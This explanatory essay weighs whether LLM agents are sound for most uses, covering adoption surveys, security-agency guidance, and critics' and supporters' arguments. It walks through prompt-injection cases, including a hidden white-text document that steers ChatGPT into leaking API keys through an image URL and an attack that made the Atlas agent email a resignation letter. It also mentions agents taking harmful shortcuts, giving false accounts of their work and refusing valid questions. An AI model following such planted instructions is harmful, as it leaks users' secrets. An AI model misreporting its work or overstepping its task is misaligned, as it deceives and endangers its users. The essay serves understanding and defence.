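# Are LLM-based agents a sound choice for most real-world uses, given their security and reliability limits?

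## What an LLM agent is and what the question asks

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose actions and carry them out through other software. For example, an agent with the right access can cancel a subscription for you, rather than just explain how to do it as a chatbot would. Firms use agents mostly to write and fix software, and on a smaller scale in customer service, sales and finance.

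People disagree about how widely agents should be used. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Many companies that build and run agents think narrow permissions and human review already make them usable for many more tasks. Some engineers would give most of the same work to ordinary software that uses a language model at one or two fixed points.

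### How the loop works

For example, a traveller whose airline has just cancelled her flight from Lisbon to Vienna might tell an LLM agent that she needs to be in Vienna by 2 p.m. tomorrow and will pay at most €150 extra. The program around the model combines her request, the developer's standing instructions and a list of tools into one long text. There are four tools: one reads her booking, one searches for flights, one changes a booking and charges her card, and one sends email. Each is listed with a short description and the format for requests to it.

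The model takes in the whole text and produces a continuation. The continuation might be a request, in the right form, to search for flights from Lisbon to Vienna tomorrow. Engineers call such a request a tool call. The model only writes the request; the surrounding program runs the search, appends the results to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

The results show a direct flight for €210 extra, which is over her limit. So the model requests the conditions of her ticket, which allow free rebooking on the airline's own flights after a cancellation. It searches again, for that airline only, and finds a connection through Frankfurt that lands at 13:10. It requests the change, receives a confirmation number, and emails her hotel. Then it writes her a short message with no tool call, which the program treats as the end of the task. The model has run six times, and nobody set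 the order of the steps beforehand.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The feedback matters because the model can only guess whether a seat is available until the airline replies. The guide also recommends a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds, so that a model does not keep searching forever. It also warns that errors can compound. If the first search had used the wrong date, every later step would have built on that mistake, and the traveller would have received a message about a flight she could not use.

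### Chatbots, workflows and a loose word

A chatbot with the same request would have produced advice, and the traveller would have done the rest herself. A workflow is harder to tell from an agent. It is a program that follows steps a developer has fixed in advance and calls a language model only at set points. An airline could write one for cancelled flights. It would look up the booking, call a model once to turn the passenger's message into a latest arrival time and a price limit, search the airline's flights, sort them, and offer the first three. The model never chooses what happens next. The program follows the same steps for every passenger, so it could not offer a flight to Bratislava and a train to someone who would be happy with that. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended problems where the developer cannot foresee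 the number of steps.

Few people keep to this distinction. In *Building effective agents*, a blog post on Anthropic's guide, Willison complains that most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. This loose usage affects the statistics. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts as an agent any AI system with tools that let it take actions, which would include many workflows.

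*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the practitioners behind 86 systems in production or pilot use, conducted between April and November 2025. Of the surveyed systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and the researchers describe the usual design as a static workflow. The sample probably leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, and they ask readers not to treat the numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence. Even so, many of the systems that companies report as "agents" seem closer to the airline's fixed program than to the free-running loop.

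### Assistive use, unattended use and what can go wrong

In assistive use, a person checks the agent's output before it takes effect, as when the traveller sees the Frankfurt connection and approves it before the agent pays. In unattended use, nobody checks first, and the agent charges her card without her approval. One task can contain both, since she may let the agent search freely but insist on seeing the price before it pays. Human oversight is any arrangement by which a person approves, watches, interrupts or reviews what an agent does. It includes reading the confirmation email afterwards, although that does not make the use assistive.

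Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls from its customers' systems and found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, while 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Both figures are uncertain because Claude itself made the classifications and Anthropic can see little of what its customers' staff do before or after a call. Having a human in the loop "in some way" is also much weaker than having one check every action. The 0.8% is a share of individual calls, so if the irreversible ones were spread evenly, a task of 125 calls would contain one on average. People also drift towards unattended use as they get used to an agent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users let every action through without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%, although the experienced users also interrupt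 more often.

An agent's failure rate is the share of attempts at a task in which it fails to achieve what its user asked for or breaks a stated rule. Booking a seat for €180 extra is a failure, even though the traveller reaches Vienna on time. The failure rate doesn't measure how severe or predictable the failures are, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures reliability separately from average success. The paper's examples of real failures include a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation, so a use that should have been assistive became unattended.

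The damage a failure can do depends on what the agent can access. Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as necessary. For the traveller's agent, that might mean permission to change one booking and spend €150, both expiring that night. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give examples of excessive access, such as an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Least privilege limits the damage from both mistakes and prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads to make it follow their instructions instead of its user's.

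### How widely firms use agents

Large companies are adopting agents quickly. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation had moved past experiments and pilots and was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

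The share of survey respondents who credit AI with raising earnings has not grown with adoption. Across organisations of all sizes, 37% said AI had made some contribution to earnings before interest and tax, compared with 39% in the previous year's edition by Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025). The question covered all kinds of AI, including chatbots, so the result doesn't show how agents in particular affect earnings. A Gartner survey of 2,002 technology executives, run from May to July, also covered AI in general. According to IT-Online's *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (2026), 13% of chief information officers reported significant or transformational value from AI so far.

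Deloitte surveyed 501 senior leaders of US businesses specifically about agents. According to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), 42% were still testing small numbers of agents, 43% were expanding them across functions, and 15% had reached full production with several agents working together. Many of the 15% used their agents for low-risk, low-return work. This caution is roughly what the security agencies recommend, and it may partly explain why the earnings are hard to find.

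Surveys by consultancies lean towards big firms. The US Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample and finds much less AI use. The bureau's working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI of any kind in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Two thirds of the firms using AI used it only to augment tasks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts overall use at 17% to 20% from December to early May. Since agents are only one kind of AI, the share of American firms that formally use them must be smaller.

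PYMNTS found that 89% of large US companies use agentic AI, yet 78% would limit agents to reading company directories, and only 20% would let them complete tasks, with or without approval. Companies' willingness to let agents act can also fall. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in VentureBeat's July survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents, 75% allowed some changes to live systems based on automated tests without human review, or were preparing to allow this within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. A 19-point fall in one month is steep enough that a change in who answered may explain part of it.

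### What "sound" and "most" mean

An agent is a sound choice for a given use if its expected benefits outweigh its expected drawbacks, the worst-case harm is limited, and no better alternative exists. A firm can adopt agents widely without meeting these conditions.

The downsides of using an agent include the fee for running the model, the harm from failures multiplied by how often they happen, and the verification cost, which is the time and money spent checking whether the work is right. If the agent saves the traveller forty minutes but she spends thirty rereading the fare rules to make sure, she has gained ten minutes.

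The worst case needs its own condition because rare, severe failures may barely change an average. An agent that saved every user forty minutes but emptied one bank account in a hundred thousand might well have a positive expected value, yet few people would want to use it. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score for this reason. A €150 spending limit makes the worst case much less severe without changing how often the agent fails.

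Instead of using an agent, the traveller could ring the airline, or the airline could offer its fixed program. The security agencies add another option, which is to abolish a low-value process rather than automate it. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 83% of the practitioners who had compared their agent with other software or with human labour preferred the agent. But all of them had a deployed agent, so teams that made the comparison and chose something else would not appear in the sample.

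"Most real-world uses" is the vaguer part of the question. It can mean most kinds of task, most of what people use agents for today, or most of the economic value. Two people who agree about every individual use can still give opposite answers if one counts kinds of task and the other weights each use by its economic value.

If each kind of task counts once, however often people do it, then rebooking flights, reconciling invoices and planning factory maintenance each count as much as fixing code. Agents have little track record on most of these tasks. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* cites McKinsey figures in which 12% of respondents report scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. An answer about most kinds of task therefore has to be extrapolated from a few.

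Today's use is very different because it is concentrated in one field. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's data, and no other field accounts for more than a few per cent, so a verdict on current use depends heavily on how well agents do at coding. However, the data come from one provider, and counting tool calls gives extra weight to jobs with many steps, which coding jobs tend to have. People also keep using agents where they work, so a good record in present use shows little about the tasks that people have not yet given them.

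Economic value is the hardest of the three to measure. Anthropic compared about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 with freelance job postings and estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25%. A freelancer's price is a rough guide to what a firm gains, since the firm must still check the work and pay for failures. The financial gains from AI may also lie outside the areas where agents are most used. In the survey that Tinkoff and colleagues report, respondents most often saw AI cut costs in supply chains, service operations and manufacturing, but the fewest were scaling agents in manufacturing.

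A hospital group might have ten kinds of office work, with agents a sound choice for two of them, writing internal software and sorting documents. If those two make up 70% of what its agents do, agents are sound for most of its present use but unsound for most of its kinds of task. If most of the money is in billing, which is one of the other eight, agents are also unsound for most of the work by value, though that would change if they could be trusted with billing.

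## The case that most deployment is premature

If the hospital group gave its billing to an agent, the agent would need patients' records, would read emails from patients and insurers, and would submit claims and pay refunds. A mistake could reveal someone's diagnosis or send money to the wrong account. The six security agencies and several well-known critics think organisations are giving agents this kind of work too early. The critics include the security researcher Bruce Schneier, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal. They stress different problems, but their arguments fit together into one with five premises:

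1. Agents fail often enough to matter.
2. Their failures are hard to predict.
3. Outsiders can steer agents through what the agents read.
4. The uses that promise most need private data, outside content and the power to act, all at once.
5. Controls strong enough to bound the harm remove much of the usefulness.

Therefore most such uses should wait.

All five premises are empirical, although "enough" and "much" also depend on how much harm people are willing to accept. The premises support two arguments for waiting, and either would be enough alone. The first is that agents fail often and unpredictably, and the controls needed to prevent the resulting harm are too burdensome. The second is that outsiders can steer agents, the valuable uses expose agents to outsiders, and the controls needed to prevent harm from attacks are also too burdensome. The claim about controls matters most because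 both arguments rely on it.

The conclusion applies only to uses that combine private data, outside content and the power to act. It applies to most real-world uses only if most of them combine all three, whether measured by kinds of task, current use or economic value.

### Mistakes that are common and hard to foresee

Staff make mistakes too, so an agent's high failure rate supports waiting only if its mistakes cost more than it saves, compared with the staff or software it would replace. In 2025 the record looked poor. Marcus, in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, wrote that agents had not become the success that big technology companies had promised for that year. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu. Agents have improved a lot since then, so these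 examples are weak evidence about current failure rates.

In *AI agents hype versus reality redux*, Marcus also argues that nobody can build reliable agents of any kind without solving hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up plausible falsehoods, and that no principled solution exists. This seems too strong, because a billing office could manage without a principled solution if made-up entries became rare and its staff could easily catch the rest.

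Unpredictable failures are harder to manage than those a firm can foresee and work around. If the agent always misread handwritten invoices, the office could send those to a clerk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent can respond to identical prompts with different actions, partly because models produce text with some randomness. They also describe how an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because updates require a restart. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent becomes less consistent as it gets more control, though they knew of no rigorous work on agents' consistency. Rabanser and colleagues have since begun to measure it.

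The billing office could budget for errors without knowing which claims would be wrong, if it knew that one in 200 would be and never by more than €500. Motor insurers likewise don't know which drivers will crash, but they know roughly how many will and what the crashes will cost. Unpredictability therefore counts against deployment only if firms can't get trustworthy estimates of this kind. The agencies give some reason to think they can't. They say that many methods for evaluating agent security are still evolving, can be sensitive to small changes of wording, and only partly capture real conditions.

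### Attackers and access

*We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT that a researcher named Bargury demonstrated. The attacker disguises a document as a company's meeting policy and shares it to the victim's Google Drive. The document contains a 300-word instruction in white, size-one text that a person is unlikely to notice but the model still reads. When the victim asks ChatGPT to summarize a meeting, the hidden text directs the model to search the drive for API keys, the secret codes that programs use to log in to services. The model then adds the keys to the web address of an image on an outside server, and requesting the image sends the keys to that server. Schneier concluded that no agentic system was secure against such attacks.

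Developers can block a trick they know about, but Schneier and Raghavan argue in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* that attackers have an endless supply of others, because a language model receives trusted commands and untrusted material through the same channel. A drive-through worker knows that a customer has no authority to ask for the money in the till, but a model receives both the customer's words and the manager's instructions simply as text. Schneier and Raghavan call the problem unsolvable, yet in the next paragraph they say they don't know whether anyone could build an immune model. The second claim is easier to defend and is enough to support the argument for waiting.

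The case that most deployment is premature doesn't depend on most attacks succeeding. If one hostile email in a hundred succeeded, and the attempts were independent, someone who sent a hundred would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Attacks differ from ordinary mistakes because an attacker can keep trying and can aim for the failure that does the most damage.

The potential damage depends on what the agent can access. In an interview in Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025), Whittaker gives the example of an agent that arranges dinner with friends. It needs a calendar to find a time, a browser to find a restaurant, a credit card to book it, and contacts and messages to tell everyone. A hacker could insert an instruction into the exchange where the friends are supposed to agree on a time. This access also threatens people who never chose to use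 an agent, since they may have sent private messages to someone who did. Tiwari and Whittaker, in *AI Agent, AI Spy*, argue that encryption gives little protection if the operating system can screenshot a message after the app decrypts it.

Many people grant such access anyway. Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus called OpenClaw, software for running personal agents, "a weaponized aerosol". His main fear was that users were giving their agents full access to passwords and databases. The article also covers Moltbook, a site where such agents read one another's posts, so one malicious post could reach millions of them.

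Whittaker's dinner example is convincing for personal assistants, but it is less clear that the most valuable uses in general need all three kinds of access. An agent that fixes a bug in public code may read outside content and run commands without holding any private data. Another agent might search a company's confidential files without an internet connection. To support their conclusion, critics have to show that splitting up access this way would spoil the most important uses. Schneier comes closest to a general argument in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, an essay written with Raghavan. He says that agents must read untrusted sources to be useful, so the access that makes them valuable also exposes them to attack.

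### What safety would cost

That essay describes a trilemma in which an agent can be at most two of fast, smart and secure. A fast and smart agent has no time to verify what it reads. A smart and secure one is slow because something other than AI has to check everything. A fast and secure one must use a model with deliberately limited abilities. For the drive-through, Schneier and Raghavan would choose speed and security, with an agent that is trained narrowly on food orders and passes anything else to a manager.

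The trilemma is plausible, but Schneier does not measure how much speed or ability a firm would have to give up. The loss also varies with the task. A billing agent could prepare claims overnight for a clerk to check in the morning, and the delay would not matter. But if checking a claim took the clerk as long as writing it, the agent would be pointless.

Waiting is justified only if an agent with controls in place is worse than the alternatives or still poses too great a risk of severe harm. The time that controls take is not enough reason by itself. If an agent saves the billing office 100 hours a month, and permissions, monitoring and review use up 60 of them, the office still saves 40 hours.

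### The six agencies' guidance

The most authoritative call for caution is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the American agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. In it, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five categories. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. Design and configuration risks come from an insecure set-up, such as checking permissions only when the system starts. Behaviour risks arise when an agent misreads a goal, finds a harmful shortcut or follows an attacker's instructions. Structural risks arise when agents and tools depend on one another, so that one error spreads through the system. Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which agent or design choice caused an outcome.

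The agencies illustrate privilege risks with an organisation that uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert, and the logs look legitimate because the actions are recorded under a trusted identity.

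This scenario is hypothetical, and much of it could happen with ordinary software given the same access. Narrower permissions and regular reviews would have greatly reduced the damage. The scenario is good evidence that careless deployment is dangerous, but it doesn't show that careful deployment would make the agent useless. The agencies don't really argue that it would. They say organisations should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. An organisation could accept that advice even if it expected to lose a lot of useful work.

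The agencies say that agents can automate repetitive, well-defined, low-risk tasks, and they recommend starting with these and extending access in phases. Their position on riskier work is less clear. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but they also recommend that high-stakes actions go ahead only after several agents agree and a person approves. An organisation that strictly followed the first recommendation wouldn't need the second, so perhaps the agencies expect many to ignore the first. They also don't set a threshold for "low-risk", so two firms could follow the guidance and reach different decisions about the same task.

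### Objections to full autonomy

Mitchell and her co-authors, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, object to a narrower class of system. They rank AI systems on a scale of five levels. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths the developer has written; at the third, it chooses which tool to call; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes new code and runs it. They argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that nobody should develop systems at the fifth level. They think semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

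The traveller's rebooking agent would be one level below the top, so this argument doesn't rule it out. Coding agents are harder to place. The paper defines full autonomy, the top level, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent that can touch only one project's files may not count, even though it writes and runs code. How coding agents are classified matters a lot because coding is the largest current use of agents.

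The paper reviews product claims and earlier research but contains no measurements of harm. It also acknowledges that some benefits grow with autonomy, such as how much help an agent can give. Rising risk makes the highest level of autonomy unacceptable only if the risk outgrows those benefits. The paper's main argument that it does is that a system free to write and run any code could override human control.

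### Gartner's forecasts

Supporters of waiting can also point to a forecast from the technology research and advisory firm Gartner (2025). In June 2025 it predicted that organisations would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Its analyst Anushree Verma said that most projects at the time were early experiments, driven mainly by hype and often misapplied.

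This is a forecast whose deadline is more than a year away. Even if it comes true, it will be poor evidence that agents are unsafe, because two of the three reasons are about money. Cancelling projects can also be sensible. A firm that tries agents on five tasks and keeps three has cancelled 40% of its projects and may be very happy with the result. Some of the cancelled projects may also never have involved agents. Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025) reports Gartner's estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI are genuine, while many others have rebranded chatbots and assistants.

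Gartner doesn't expect agents to fail in the long run. It predicts that they will make at least 15% of daily work decisions autonomously by 2028, according to The National CIO Review's *Gartner Predicts Most Agentic AI Projects Will Fail by 2027*. In The Nation's *Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be cancelled*, Verma criticized current models as too immature to achieve complex business goals by themselves.

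### "Not yet" and "not ever"

People who want to wait disagree about what they are waiting for. The agencies want better security practices, tests and standards first. When an interviewer asked Whittaker whether she opposed agents in principle or just how companies were building them, she called it "an implementation concern". In the session that Digital Watch transcribed, she said agents worked acceptably in some cases with a clear objective, such as customer support. She wants app developers to be able to block agents, and she wants mathematical proof that some components behave correctly before governments and armed forces rely on them. Tiwari and Whittaker add that agents should have no access to sensitive apps by default. Companies could make some of these changes with existing technology, but Tiwari and Whittaker see no obvious fix for the underlying problem, according to Internet Safety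 Labs' account of their talk.

Schneier and Raghavan set a harder condition, since they think resisting prompt injection requires fundamental advances in AI science. Marcus comes closest to "not ever" for LLM agents. A reader's comment on his newsletter quotes him predicting that agents will eventually save people enormous amounts of time, but seriously doubting that language models can be the basis for them. Mitchell and her co-authors reject full autonomy outright but accept agents that people still partly control.

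If the hospital group is waiting for better tests and standards, it can try agents on low-risk tasks now and reconsider them for billing in a year or two. If it agrees with Marcus, it should plan its billing around something other than an LLM agent. In either case, patients and insurers will keep paying for the present billing system's mistakes while the group waits.

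## The case for deploying agents now within limits

The hospital group already trusts its billing to people who can misread a form or believe a fake invoice. It limits the damage by capping what each clerk may pay out, having a supervisor approve large refunds, and auditing the accounts. Many developers and users of agents think the same methods make agents usable today. They add that restricting an agent's permissions can limit the harm when the model makes a mistake, and that supervision can loosen as the agent builds a track record. They also argue that failure rates are falling, that delay costs money, and that some failures only appear in use.

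### Firms already manage fallible people

Many who make this case sell agents or software for controlling them, so independent support matters. Some comes from *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, in the newsletter Understanding AI. It argues that employers have always handed work to people who might pursue their own goals, and that the usual methods of supervision work well enough despite their drawbacks. Organisations often split a high-stakes decision into writing a proposal, reviewing it and carrying it out. Even if an agent could design a factory in five minutes, building it would take months or years, so a week of human review would add little delay.

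*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Jensen and Meckling's 1976 economic theory of agency costs, the costs of having someone else act for you, to AI agents. These costs are what you spend on monitoring the other party, what it costs to bind them to limits, and the loss from decisions they still make that you wouldn't have made. Giving an AI agent more power to act reduces monitoring costs but increases the loss from such decisions. A firm may therefore sensibly accept some bad decisions if preventing them would cost more than they do.

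OpenAI extends the comparison from mistakes to deception. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), it likens prompt injection against the agent in its Atlas web browser to scams and social engineering, which trick people into giving up money, information or access. It expects that nobody will ever fully solve either problem. OpenAI wants users to trust the agent as they would a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend, but it doesn't claim to have reached that goal. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, stating the same aim in a post that also called prompt injection an unsolved problem.

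The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading and accuses OpenAI of shifting responsibility onto users. Scams exploit human inattention and trust, which training can improve, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that only developers can fix. That difference is a good reason for OpenAI to keep working on a fix, but it doesn't show that firms should wait for one. The billing office loses the same €500 whether a fraudster fools its clerk or its agent. The choice between them depends on how often each is fooled and how much each can lose, and the comparison with scams alone doesn't establish either.

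### Permissions can limit the harm

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) assumes that some attacks will succeed and recommends building the controls a person would need in the agent's position. For example, customer-service workers who can issue refunds hear false stories and even threats, so employers use ordinary software to cap refunds and flag suspicious emails.

Computer viruses are an encouraging precedent for deploying agents within limits. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, doubts that the average user ever learned to avoid viruses. He thinks they have been contained much better on mobile phones, which tightly restrict what software can do. He is still sceptical of browser agents as a whole.

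Some restrictions are easier to apply to agents than to staff. An employee may do a dozen jobs in a week, so employers often grant more access than any one job needs. As Understanding AI notes, a firm can start a separate copy of an agent for each task, give it only the files for that task, and delete it afterwards. The newsletter's writer found approval requests much less useful. He often didn't understand them, and he soon let Claude Code run many common commands without approval. He relied more on its access being limited to files in one folder.

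*To Scale AI Agents Successfully, Think of Them Like Team Members* (Telang, Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) recommends putting ordinary software between the agent and the systems it changes. The agent proposes a refund, and the software checks it against fixed rules before paying it. If the limit is €500, a fraudulent email might persuade the agent to propose a €5,000 refund, but the software would reject it. This is the strongest part of the case for deployment because it works even when the model is wrong. It still requires permissions narrow enough to prevent serious harm but broad enough for useful work, and critics doubt that both are possible at once.

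### Supervision can loosen with a track record

Telang and his co-authors, one of whom founded a company that sells agent software, describe an "autonomy ladder". On the lowest rung, the agent writes drafts that a person reviews. Next, it uses approved internal sources to answer questions. It then proposes actions, such as refunds, for a person to confirm. On the top rung, it acts alone within narrow limits, but only after the controls have been shown to work. Many firms may never need the top rung. The benefits consultancy OneDigital uses AI to speed up its consultants' research, with the consultants still in charge.

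Products already allow much of this adjustment. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) explains that users can allow, block or require approval for each kind of action. Someone might let Claude read her calendar but require approval for invitations. Claude Code users can also review and approve a whole plan before work starts. Experienced users approve fewer individual steps, but in Anthropic's data they interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. This doesn't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

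A track record is evidence only about the conditions in which the agent earned it. Suppose the billing agent handles 1,000 typical claims without a serious error. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 30 errors in the next 10,000 claims. If none of the 1,000 claims came from a fraudster, the record is little evidence of how the agent would handle fraud. The record also loses some of its value whenever the developer updates the model, because the new version may behave differently overnight in a way that an experienced clerk would not.

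### The cost of waiting

Supporters of deploying agents now think that caution based on old failure rates will keep firms waiting too long. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on its staff's most challenging tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The company concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. These are a developer's figures about its own product and mostly concern coding, so they are weak evidence about other work such as billing.

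A writer for the technology publisher O'Reilly, whose own company builds infrastructure for agents, says firms must use them because the productivity gains are large and competitors will take them. Fuller (2026) thinks companies are missing out on AI's value because they haven't reorganised work around it. If reorganising takes a year or two, a firm that waits for better agents will also be late in learning to use them.

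The billing office can roughly estimate what delay costs. If an agent saves 40 hours a month after the time spent on controls, waiting a year forgoes 480 hours of savings, worth €14,400 at €30 an hour. Suppose the agent also adds some risk of a privacy breach that would cost €500,000. Deploying now is then better on average only if that added risk is below about 3% a year. This argument for deploying now therefore depends heavily on whether permissions and supervision keep severe harm rare.

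Falling failure rates also make waiting more attractive. If serious errors halved every year, a firm that waited a year would miss that year's savings but avoid the year with the most errors. Rapid progress is therefore a good reason to reconsider often, but not by itself a reason to deploy today. The case for starting now is much stronger for uses where the agent already saves money and its mistakes do little harm.

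### Some failures appear only in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff saw unwanted behaviour that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do.

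Ordinary firms make smaller discoveries of the same kind. Telang and colleagues describe a company whose lawyers insisted that its support agent never mention a certain competitor. The agent kept doing so because the company's help articles included legitimate comparisons with that competitor. When engineers tightened the rules, the agent began refusing valid questions. A general test of the model would probably not have revealed this problem, because it came from the company's own documents and rule.

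These cases support small, closely watched trials but give little support to wide release. Trials can also affect outsiders, as one of the failures at OpenAI did before staff could undo it. The hospital could learn a lot at less risk by having the agent process last year's claims, or work alongside a clerk without submitting anything. It wouldn't learn how real fraudsters respond to the agent, but it would find many of the ordinary mistakes before they affected any patient.

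### Where agents differ from employees

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that delegating to people works because of institutions that have grown up around it, and that these don't automatically fit software. Outsiders can use anything an agent reads to steer it. An agent also works faster than people can review, bears no responsibility, and is poor at signaling doubt. None of these differences rules out deployment, but they often require changes to controls designed for employees.

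Agents can also share weaknesses more than employees do, because copies of one model respond to a trick in much the same way, while clerks differ in what they will believe. An attacker can often use the same product to test tricks in private until one works. In an example from OpenAI, a malicious email succeeded in 50% of tests when the user made one particular request. If 10,000 firms had run the same agent on that email with the same request, the email would have fooled about 5,000 of the agents.

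Buying models from several suppliers may not improve security much. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure the smallest number of distinct attacks needed to break a given share of a group of models. Breaking 85% of a group of 20 models takes 17 attacks if each model has its own weakness, but only one if the same attack works on 17 of them.

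In one experiment, researchers trained 20 programs that recognise handwritten digits on labels from a single "teacher" program. Attackers then needed substantially fewer attacks to break 85% of the group, although the programs were individually about as easy to break as before. The researchers also found signs of this effect in language models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus. They assumed an attacker with full access to the models' internals, so the results don't show how easily an outsider could exploit a commercial agent.

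Shared training may not be the only cause of correlated errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies made more closely correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. Whether this holds outside those simulations is an open question.

Supporters can reply that a developer can also fix a shared weakness in every copy of an agent at once, whereas an employer who discovers a new scam has to warn every clerk, and some will forget. For example, OpenAI built an automated attacker that found a way to make the Atlas agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. The company then trained a new version of the model to resist such attacks and delivered it to all Atlas users.

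This is a good reply when the developer finds the weakness first. If criminals find it first, they can use it against every copy until the developer fixes it. OpenAI also expects attackers to keep adapting, so each repair may last only until they find a way around it. Firms still need narrow permissions to limit the damage before each fix.

Limits copied from human jobs don't account for an agent's speed. Telang and colleagues would let an agent refund up to $500 without approval, the same limit as the customer-service worker in their example. But a worker who wrongly grants ten $500 refunds in an hour loses $5,000, while an agent that grants one every ten seconds loses $180,000 in the same hour. The agent therefore also needs a cap on its total refunds and an automatic stop. An employee might also question a bad instruction, but the writer for O'Reilly warns that an agent will usually carry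 it out unless told to push back.

A clerk has a reason to be careful and honest because her manager can question her, discipline her or take her to court. An agent has no such reason, and it may give a confident but false account of what it did. Supporters answer that the firm remains responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong information about bereavement fares and rejected the claim that the chatbot was effectively a separate entity. Such liability gives customers someone to hold to account and gives firms a reason to keep full records. It doesn't deter the agent itself, so firms should be wary of giving agents jobs where honesty depends on the threat of punishment, such as unsupervised control of a bank account.

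People also tend to say when they are unsure, whereas Dykstra argues that current AI systems sound about equally confident whether or not they have good grounds. There is some evidence that agents can do better. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but the company cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

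### How close this comes to the critics' view

The two sides largely agree on high-stakes uses. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* sets out five principles: keep humans in control, make agents' behaviour transparent, align agents with human values and expectations, protect privacy, and secure agents' interactions. By default, Claude Code can read files in its working folder but needs approval to change code or systems. Anthropic says people should keep control particularly before high-stakes decisions, although it doesn't define "high-stakes". It admits that its safeguards, even combined, can't guarantee protection, and asks customers to think carefully about the data, tools and permissions they give an agent.

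OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when the task allows it, to check its requests for confirmation, and to avoid broad instructions, such as telling it to handle their email however it sees fit. Schneier, a critic who thinks most deployment is premature, also accepts some use within limits. In *AI & Humans*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) think many lessons of human management apply to agents, but they would pass unusual customer cases to a person, especially those with legal or financial consequences.

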